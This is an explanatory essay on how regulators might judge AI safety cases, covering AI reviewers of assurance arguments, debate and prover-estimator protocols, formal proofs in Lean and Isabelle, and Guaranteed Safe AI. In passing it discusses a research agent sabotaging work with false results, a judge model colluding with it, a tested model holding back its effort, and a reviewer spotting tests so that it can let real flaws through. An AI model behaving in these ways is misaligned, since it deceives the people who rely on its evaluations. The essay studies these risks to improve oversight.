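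Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA and concluded that none had shown LLMs to be effective. In one test, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found for an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But such examples came from papers published before the models' training cutoff, so a model might be repeating its training data. Newer models may do much better, but showing this will take better experiments.

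Graydon and Lehman also ask whether a checklist would help human reviewers just as much. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) lists seven broad categories of defeater taken from published cases, and could serve as such a checklist. A checklist can't produce made-up faults, and the reviewer still does the thinking.

### Debate

A model that lists defeaters still leaves people to decide which ones are right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate, a method meant to make that decision easier. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, usually a person or a model imitating one. In its simplest form it goes like this:

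1. The defender splits its claim into smaller claims that together imply it.
2. The critic picks one that it says is false.
3. The defender splits that claim in turn, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.
4. The judge rules on that claim alone, and the winner gets the reward in training.

In a debate about M2, the critic might pick premise (3). The defender splits it into one claim for each change to the model, the critic picks the claim about the change made in the sixth week, and Ben reads a single entry in the training log. If every claim splits into three and the debate goes ten levels deep, Ben has to check only one of the 59,049 claims at the bottom of the full argument.

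This works if every step is deductive. If a conclusion is false, at least one of the claims under it must then be false too, so a good enough critic can trace the falsehood down to the lowest level of the argument. If a step is only suggestive, its conclusion may be false even though all the claims under it are true, and the critic has no false claim to pick. Debate therefore needs the same strictness that Rushby demands of safety cases.

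*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that debate can let a judge limited to fairly quick checks settle any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to verify. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other. Real debaters have limits, and nobody knows how powerful debate would be with them.

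In the experiments that Buhl and colleagues review, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but so far it hasn't when there was little or no such difference. Ben usually lacks such information, so this is mildly encouraging. But the critic also needs the developer's records, because it can't point to the search tool that someone attached to M2 if nobody recorded it.

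### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case that a developer might one day write using debate. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The sketch has four main claims:

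1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small in use, because the company keeps training the agent through debate.
4. Errors at this rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Claim (4) rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one session is about one in ten million. But an agent that behaves perfectly for 999 sessions and badly throughout the next also has an average error rate of 0.1%. The argument therefore depends heavily on debate being able to catch bad actions and on claim (3), with retraining frequent enough to interrupt a run of them.

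The four claims rest on several assumptions, and the sketch is frank about how well each is supported.

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails | Support in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent explores all good strategies in training | It never tries certain winning arguments, so training can't reinforce them | No reliable method yet |
| No obfuscated arguments | A false argument survives because nobody can find the flaw | A new form of debate, then still unpublished |
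| Stability | Tiny changes in probability reverse the answer | None given |
| Good human input | Debaters win by exploiting the judges' biases | Possible experiments; expected to be among the hardest parts |
| Low stakes | A few bad actions are enough for a disaster | Plausible for the sealed agent, probably not for the most dangerous systems |

Debate can also miss a change in the meaning of a word. In one branch of an argument about M2, "ability" might mean what the model can do alone, and in another, what it can do with a search tool. Each claim could be true under its own meaning of the word while the conclusion is false, and a judge who sees only one claim at the bottom of the argument wouldn't notice. Some forms of debate let the critic cross-examine the defender about such inconsistencies, but the form used in the sketch doesn't.

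Conversely, some true claims may be impossible to break into steps. An experienced researcher may correctly predict that an experiment will fail, but have no argument beyond having seen many similar experiments. Anna's confidence in M2 was based partly on this kind of experience.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The sketch has also had little outside checking. Feakins and colleagues list it among works on alignment safety cases, none of which had been formally peer reviewed by March 2026.

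### Flaws that nobody can find

The assumption about obfuscated arguments matters most for whether a safety case can be judged sufficient. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find, even if both know it has one.

For example, suppose a number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A defender claims that the number is prime, and splits this into a million smaller claims, each stating that it has no factor in a certain range. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the smaller claims is false. But no known method could find the factors of such a number in a reasonable time on today's computers, so the critic can't tell which claim is false. Under the classic rules, a debater who can't identify a flaw in the other side's argument loses, so a dishonest defender can at least avoid defeat.

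A long safety argument written by an AI system could have the same structure. Ben may have good reason to think one of its 1,000 steps is wrong, even though neither he nor any AI critic can find it. If he rejects every such argument, he will also reject sound ones, because a sound argument and an obfuscated one look alike at every step anyone can examine.

Prover-estimator debate is a proposed solution. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones as before, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to give each of them a probability, so it can express doubt without locating the flaw. If it gives each of 1,000 independent claims a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. If the analysis behind the protocol is right, its rewards make using an obfuscated argument a losing strategy.

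The same example shows why the protocol needs stability. If the estimator gives 99.99% for each claim instead of 99.9%, the result rises from 37% to about 90%. The verdict on the whole argument depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in each estimate, which nobody could check. The protocol gives no answer to unstable questions like this, which is safe but doesn't help a regulator who needs a decision. A safety case may well be unstable in this sense, because it usually needs a great many claims to be true together.

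The protocol also requires that the estimator need only moderately more computing power than the prover (at most a polynomial factor), and that ordinary training methods be able to produce two systems that play this well. Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that the protocol could avoid obfuscated arguments, but called this an open question.

### Whether AI reviewers would make sufficiency absolute

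The best version of the absolute view relies on an imagined competent reviewer with full access and plenty of time. An AI system might come close to that reviewer. Every regulator could also use the same system, in which case their verdicts would rarely differ.

This agreement is weak evidence that the case is sufficient, however, because it comes from sharing a reviewer. If next year's model finds a flaw that this year's model missed, the same unchanged case will go from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. On the absolute view, the flaw was there all along, and the first model's approval was only evidence that the case was sufficient. That seems the right way to treat an AI reviewer's verdict. In practice, the standard now depends on the best available critic instead of what a particular official knows.

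Debate is still an improvement, because Ben, as the judge, only has to understand the disputed step instead of all 400 pages. But he now depends on the critic to have picked the right step, and he can't check that himself.

The critic may also have the same blind spots as the author. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to list defeaters for the same project. Neither found the one he considered most important, though they did find the general type. He warns that models with similar training data aren't independent. He also estimated the total number of defeaters from the overlap between the lists, and got about 30 from the models' top 20s. He doesn't take this figure seriously, and shared blind spots are a good reason not to. Suppose there are really 60 defeaters, and neither model can find half of them. If each finds 20 of the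 other 30, they will have about 13 in common, and the usual formula gives 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31, which misses roughly the 30 that neither model can find.

A second AI reviewer can therefore add much less assurance than it seems to. In the earlier example, when a reviewer who catches 80% of serious flaws finds none, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to 4.8%. If a second reviewer with the same success rate but independent errors also finds none, the chance falls to 1%, but it stays at 4.8% if the second reviewer is a copy that makes exactly the same errors.

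An AI system's review is even less reliable if another copy of the same model wrote the safety case. A model that checks its own draft will already have removed the flaws it can detect, so its copy will miss most of those that remain. A success rate of 80% on other people's safety cases wouldn't apply. This is a problem for reviews like the one in Anthropic's August risk report, where the company's own model examined its argument.

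So a developer who relies on an AI reviewer needs a separate argument that the reviewer is competent and isn't working against the people who use it. The debate sketch already needs such an argument. Its judge is a model trained to imitate human judgment, and Buhl and colleagues worry that it might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They suggest testing whether the judge is capable of such deception. That would be another inability argument, and it would rest on the same three premises that were missing from the case for M2. Buhl and colleagues admit it may fail for a sufficiently capable judge.

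If people can't check the argument that the reviewer is reliable either, they need a reviewer for that argument, and so on. To stop this, at least one argument in the chain has to be simple enough for people to judge themselves. Planting known flaws in safety cases and counting how many the reviewer finds would be a reasonable start. If it finds all of 50 planted flaws, the testers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6% of flaws of that kind. But people can plant only flaws they can think of, and a reviewer that recognised the test could find every planted flaw and still let a real one through.

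## Checking a complete safety argument by machine

Reviewers who can't check an AI system's argument may still be able to trust a much smaller program that checks it for them. A proof assistant does this by testing every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. Isabelle and Lean are two of the best known.

The author writes the definitions, theorem, proof, and axioms (statements the proof uses without proving them) in an artificial language with an exact grammar. A large part of the software helps the author find a proof, and a small part, the kernel, checks it. Only the kernel has to be correct, because it rejects any invalid step, whether the step comes from a bug in the search software or from an AI system. Kernels are often only a few thousand lines long, so specialists can read them in full.

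Ben, the regulator, couldn't follow the 400-page analysis of M2 that an AI system had written. If it were a formal proof, he could run the kernel on it to check whether its conclusion followed from its axioms. He wouldn't have to understand the steps, and any other reviewer would get the same answer. Bloomfield and Rushby also want deductive steps, but they rely on people rather than a program to decide whether a step is deductive.

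### The case for M2 as a formal proof

The case for M2 is short enough to write out in full in Lean:

```
axiom Model : Type
axiom Task : Type
axiom M : Model
axiom M2 : Model
axiom CanHarm : Model → Prop
axiom TriedBest : Model → Prop
axiom Passed : Model → Task → Prop

axiom evidence : ∀ t, ¬ Passed M t
axiom p1 : ∀ m, CanHarm m → TriedBest m → ∃ t, Passed m t
axiom p2 : TriedBest M
axiom p3 : CanHarm M2 → CanHarm M

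theorem M2_safe : ¬ CanHarm M2 := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := p1 M (p3 h) p2
  exact evidence t ht
```

The first seven lines introduce the vocabulary, including models and tasks, two models called M and M2, and "CanHarm", which means being able to cause H in D. In the next four lines, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ¬ means "not", and an arrow means "if ... then". These four lines contain everything the argument assumes about the two models. The first is the test result, and the other three are the premises missing from the written case: that the tasks would catch a dangerous model that tried its best (p1), that M tried its best (p2), and that M2 can't cause H unless M can (p3).

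The last three lines restate the proof given earlier in words. If M2 could cause H (the assumption h), M would have passed some task t, and the evidence rules that out.

The developer's original case contained only the first of the four statements. A sympathetic reader might have filled in the other three and accepted the case, but Lean would reject it because it doesn't supply missing statements.

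### Changing the axioms

If someone deletes p2, Lean reports an error, because the proof refers to a statement that no longer exists. No other proof can reach the conclusion from the three remaining axioms (the evidence, p1 and p3). If both models can cause H, neither tried its best, and M failed every task, then all three axioms are true but the conclusion is false, and a valid proof never leads from true axioms to a false conclusion.

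Bad axioms are a different matter.

| Change to the file | Does Lean accept the proof? | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete p2 | No | The conclusion no longer follows |
| Keep p3 after the developer gives M2 a dangerous search tool | Yes | p3 is now false |
| Replace p1, p2 and p3 with "M2 can't cause H" | Yes, with a one-line proof | The axiom is the conclusion |
| Add "M passed task 7" | Yes, and it also accepts a proof that M2 *can* cause H | The axioms contradict each other |

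The last row follows because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies everything. Reviewers can check that the axioms don't contradict each other by describing one situation in which they are all true. For the original file, an easy example is that neither model can cause H, and M tried its best and passed nothing. This shows that the axioms are consistent, but not that they are true.

Carla, the consultant, thought M2 was M under a new name. She could write the axiom "M2 = M", prove p3 from it, and get the same theorem. Lean would accept her false premise as readily as Anna's true one. But Lean can also list every axiom a theorem depends on, and that list would include "M2 = M".

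A formal proof doesn't include reviewers' confidence in its axioms, so reviewers who add up their doubts can reach different totals. Suppose a reviewer has no doubt about the test results and puts the chance of error at 5% for p1, 10% for p2 and 5% for p3. She can then be at least 80% confident that M2 is harmless. A colleague who shares her other estimates but thinks there is a 40% chance that M held back can only be at least 50% confident.

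### Three systems for real cases

Engineers have tried similar checks on assurance cases, which include safety cases and comparable arguments about security. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) presents an assurance case built in Isabelle for Tokeneer, a system that guards the door of a secure room with a card reader and a fingerprint reader.

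Tokeneer has six security requirements, which its developers had argued for only semi-formally. Foster and colleagues modelled the system with 60 variables and 38 operations, and proved that the model meets three of the requirements: the door unlocks only for someone with the right credentials, an alarm sounds if the door stays open too long, and nobody can change the configuration unless an administrator is logged on.

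Isabelle checked the argument around these proofs much less thoroughly. It checked that every claim, document and theorem the argument cites exists and is of the right kind, but not that the lower claims imply the higher ones. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier version in *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, and explain that they kept the argument outside Isabelle's logic so that it could include informal reasoning.

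Someone also has to judge whether each formula matches the requirement written in English. The Tokeneer case marks this claim as "assumed" and leaves it to human review, but the claim can easily be wrong. The second requirement is that the door should unlock automatically only at or near the user's permitted hours. The developers' proposed formula covers an operation during which Tokeneer's internal clock doesn't move, and Foster and colleagues point out that this makes a condition on the time trivial to satisfy. The kernel could accept a proof of such a formula even if the proof didn't help show that the door unlocks only at the right times.

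Foster and colleagues state that assurance cases "can never be fully formalised", because people have to validate the underlying models informally. The same team had written "rarely" a year earlier, but "never" seems right for any case about a physical system, since no proof can establish that a model matches the system.

Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014), in *Resolute*, took the opposite approach and made the assurance case itself a proof. An engineer gives the Resolute tool a model of the system's design and a set of rules. One rule, for example, is that a component receives only decrypted messages if every connection into it carries sensor data or messages that have passed through decryption. The tool then searches for a proof of the top-level claim and prints it as an assurance case.

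Gacek and colleagues tried this on the design of a small drone that was supposed to obey only its ground station. In one version of the design, a safety controller could send the drone messages that bypassed decryption. Under the same rules as before, the proof failed, and the tool marked the claims that no longer held. This check is useful because engineers change designs all the time and often forget to update the argument. When the team moved from a simplified model to the real one, which had seven times as many software components, they had to change very few rules.

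But Resolute's results depend on those rules and on the accuracy of the design model. One rule treats a program's memory as protected if the model lists the operating system as "seL4", a small operating system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Resolute checks only the label, so it would also pass a drone running a different operating system. Because users can write any rule they like, Gacek and colleagues say that the tool "can make no judgment" about how valid the resulting argument is, and they leave that to expert review.

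The CLARISSA project, whose members include Bloomfield and Rushby, checks cases written in Assurance 2.0. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) ask the people writing a case to break each claim into an object, a property and an environment. An example for ArduCopter, open-source software for flying drones, is "The ArduCopter software [object] is fit for purpose [property] in its intended environment [environment]." A program translates the whole case into facts and if-then rules, and a solver tries to derive the top-level claim from them. If the solver fails, it can print the reason, such as an unresolved defeater.

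Engineers can add their own rules. For example, a rule might forbid a case from claiming both that a system has no vulnerabilities and that it has residual security risks. A rule for ArduCopter required every assessment to be complete, and the solver found a security assessment that the case didn't record as complete.

These checks do more than confirm that every branch of a diagram ends in evidence. But each piece of evidence enters the program as a fact and each step of the argument as a rule, so a false test report or a bad inference gets through unless it conflicts with some other rule. The solver also can't report a defeater that nobody has written down, so if Anna knows about M2's search tool and hasn't recorded it, the case passes.

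Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors. A count of the faults the solver found and missed would be better evidence.

### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists have argued for decades about what such proofs are worth. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues, looking for a simpler one and using the theorem in their own work, rather than by checking a formal derivation. This process exposes mistakes. The paper argues that nobody will do any of this for a proof that a program is correct, because such proofs are long and dull. A programmer who gets back thousands of lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED" therefore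 has little reason to feel reassured.

This resembles the relative view, because it makes a proof's value depend on the people who have read it. The philosopher James Fetzer rejected that part of the argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A community can accept an invalid proof or ignore a valid one, so its opinion doesn't make a proof valid. His own objection to program verification was that logic can establish facts about an algorithm, which is abstract, but a program runs on a physical machine. Any conclusion about what the machine will do needs premises about chips and wiring, which only experience can support.

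Much of the 1979 objection no longer applies, because proof kernels can check the tedious steps and nobody has to read them. Fetzer's objection still applies to M2, because logic alone cannot establish p2, which is about how hard a particular model tried during a particular test.

Several teams read and reused Tokeneer's proofs, much as mathematicians do with a theorem. One team, led by Jim Woodcock, found conditions that nobody had proved, and made the system behave abnormally with tests that went beyond its expected use. Foster and colleagues found that the specification lacked some of the conditions needed to prove its security. The developers had known this, but thought that adding the conditions would be "very time consuming" and do little for assurance. De Millo and his colleagues expected nobody to take this kind of interest in a verified program. Tokeneer is an exception, but it supports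 their view that such interest uncovers mistakes.

Patrick Graydon, one of the two NASA researchers who tested methods for calculating confidence, wrote in *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (2015) that it wasn't clear whether formalising the safety argument itself would improve it enough to be worth the cost. Formalising might even make the argument less useful, he wrote, by limiting its audience to people who can read formal logic. He wanted experiments to settle the question.

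The European airspace case left out the handovers between regions. A proof assistant would have rejected the step from safe regions to a safe airspace. The authors could then have added the axiom "if every region is safe, the whole airspace is safe", and the proof would have succeeded. Writing that axiom might or might not have made them think of handovers. To test this, an experimenter could give the same faulty case to two groups, ask one to formalise it, and count how many people in each group find the gap.

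### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would use proofs to establish what an AI system will do to the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of methods with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A **safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
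- A **verifier** produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification if the world behaves as in the model.

For example, suppose an AI controller keeps the frequency of an electricity grid close to its target, and x is the size of the error. According to the world model, the controller halves the error every second:

x(t + 1) = 0.5 × x(t)

The specification is that the error x never goes above 1. Let V = x². Each second V falls to a quarter of its value, so if the error starts at 1 or less, it never rises above 1. V is the certificate, a kind of quantity engineers call a Lyapunov function.

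Writing a suitable V by hand would be hopeless for a real grid controlled by a neural network, but checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann therefore suggests training neural networks to serve as certificates, so that AI does the difficult search and a small trusted program does the checking. The document sets out the plans of a programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body.

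Suppose a storm then brings down a power line, and the error grows by a tenth every second instead of halving. An error of 0.5 would exceed 1 after eight seconds. The proof would still be valid, because it is about a grid in which errors halve.

Critics have concentrated on this weakness. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because its supporters still have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson writes that engineers have known about such limits for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a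 co-author of the proposal, treats these as the two most substantive critiques.

Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can include its own uncertainty. In the grid example, the model could allow the error to shrink to anything between 0 and 90% of its previous value each second, and the same V would still work. Ammann wants a modelling language that can express both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can put a number on. Supporters add that operators can compare the model with their instrument readings and switch to a simple backup controller when the two disagree. Rushby proposed much the same arrangement for unpredictable components in aircraft.

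These are good replies for a grid, where instruments take readings every second, but they don't help much with M2. A world model for a public chat service would have to predict what millions of strangers do with the service's answers, including someone who combines five harmless-looking ones in a laboratory months later. No instrument would detect that in time for a backup to take over.

Some supporters also argue that powerful AI systems will search for every weakness in our infrastructure, so only a proof covering every possible attack will be good enough. They may be right, but needing such a proof doesn't make it easier to produce.

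The safety specification is also difficult to write. For the grid, it was a single number, but for M2, somebody has to define "serious help with a biological weapon" mathematically. A ban on listed DNA sequences would miss advice on buying the equipment, and a ban on any text that makes an attack more likely might rule out a biology textbook. Ammann suggests comparing the probability of harm with the probability if the system had done nothing. This could allow the textbook if readers could easily get the same information elsewhere, but the world model would have to predict what would happen in both cases.

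She also accepts that specifications include choices about how much risk to allow, and she sensibly wants research into how the people affected could make those choices together. Because of these choices, part of every guarantee is a decision that the verifier can't check.

The programme has moved away from guarantees for frontier AI. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA hoped to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities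 anyway.

ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026 it had also concluded that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and it made cybersecurity its first application. Dalrymple's favourite idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The programme's long list of possible applications includes compilers, medical devices and clinical trials, but not general-purpose chatbots.

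Software is more promising, because its world model only has to describe a computer. In an American military research programme, expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter, and verified components such as seL4 withstood them. The proofs for those components covered ordinary code that people had written to a specification, whereas a large language model has no such specification to check it against.

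### How far AI has lowered the cost of proofs

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that its proof for about 8,700 lines of code was around 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years.

AI has made it much easier to find a proof once somebody has stated exactly what to prove. A *Nature* paper on Ammann's reading list describes an AI system trained by reinforcement learning that had reached olympiad level in formal mathematics by 2025. Kernels suit this kind of training because they can check any number of attempts without human help. Dalrymple adds that a kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. A program might pass the tests and be wrong everywhere else, while a proof has to cover every case.

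It is less clear how much work AI saves in verifying large software systems. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that people's ability to verify software had not kept pace with AI's ability to write it. In one test she mentions, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line toolkit, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, but the test did not involve proving the code correct. She notes that the effort of proof has scaled poorly with system size and expects AI tools to change this, but she doesn't estimate how far they already have. In 2026, research programmes were still aiming for large verified systems.

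Even if an AI system could produce proofs instantly, a lot of work would remain. The Tokeneer case records that its authors wrote the formal version of the first requirement on 2 April 2019 and worked on the proof until 10 April. An instant proof would still have left the first day's work, which is the part the case marks as "assumed", and the much longer job of modelling the system.

Making proofs easier to produce may even remove a safeguard. People who struggle with a proof for a week have time to notice that the requirement is badly stated. An AI system rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof has no incentive to report a flaw in the formula, such as a clock that never advances. If it also writes the formula, it may learn to write formulas that are easy to prove.

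### What reviewers still have to judge

Suppose the 400-page analysis of M2 becomes a formal proof with 300 axioms. Ben no longer has to follow the proof, but he must still decide whether the 300 axioms are true. Some may be as obscure as the original analysis, such as a claim that a certain group of the model's internal signals is inactive whenever it answers a chemistry question. An author who can't prove a difficult step can always turn it into an axiom, so the axioms Ben has to judge may be no easier than the steps the kernel has checked.

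Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and wants software to help people audit them by finding hidden assumptions and counterexamples. A regulator could also require a named source for every axiom, as in a record of completions, and forbid an AI author from adding axioms without a person's approval. Ben would then know which source to check for each axiom, but without the developer's records he would still have to refuse p2 and p3, which Anna could accept.

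Reviewers also have to decide what the theorem means. Names have no meaning in Lean, so the proof would still pass if "IsPurple" replaced "CanHarm" throughout the file. Someone could also define CanHarm as "passes at least one of the 20 tasks". That would make p1 true by definition and p2 unnecessary, and the theorem would mean only that M2 would fail all 20 tasks too. But it would still be named M2_safe, and a board member who read only the name would think it meant far more.

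A reviewer can test a definition of harm by listing a few obvious cases of harm and checking that the definition covers them all. Reviewers who can't read formal logic have to rely on someone's translation of the definition into English, and a valid proof is no evidence that the translation is right.

The checker itself is less of a worry, though programmers have found errors in the kernels of well-established proof assistants. An author can also leave a proof unfinished by writing "sorry" in place of the missing part, and Lean then gives only a warning. Either problem could mislead a reviewer who just accepts the developer's word that the proof passed. But reviewers can run the file on their own computers, have Lean list the proof's axioms, which exposes any use of "sorry", and try a second checker written by a different team. Two reviewers who take these precautions will almost always get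 the same result, however much they disagree about the axioms.

Ammann points out that people who didn't produce a proof also need a good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of M2's weights, the numbers that training produces, and Ben could compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use to find out whether the developer had trained the model further. He still wouldn't know about the search tool, because connecting a model to a tool doesn't change its weights.
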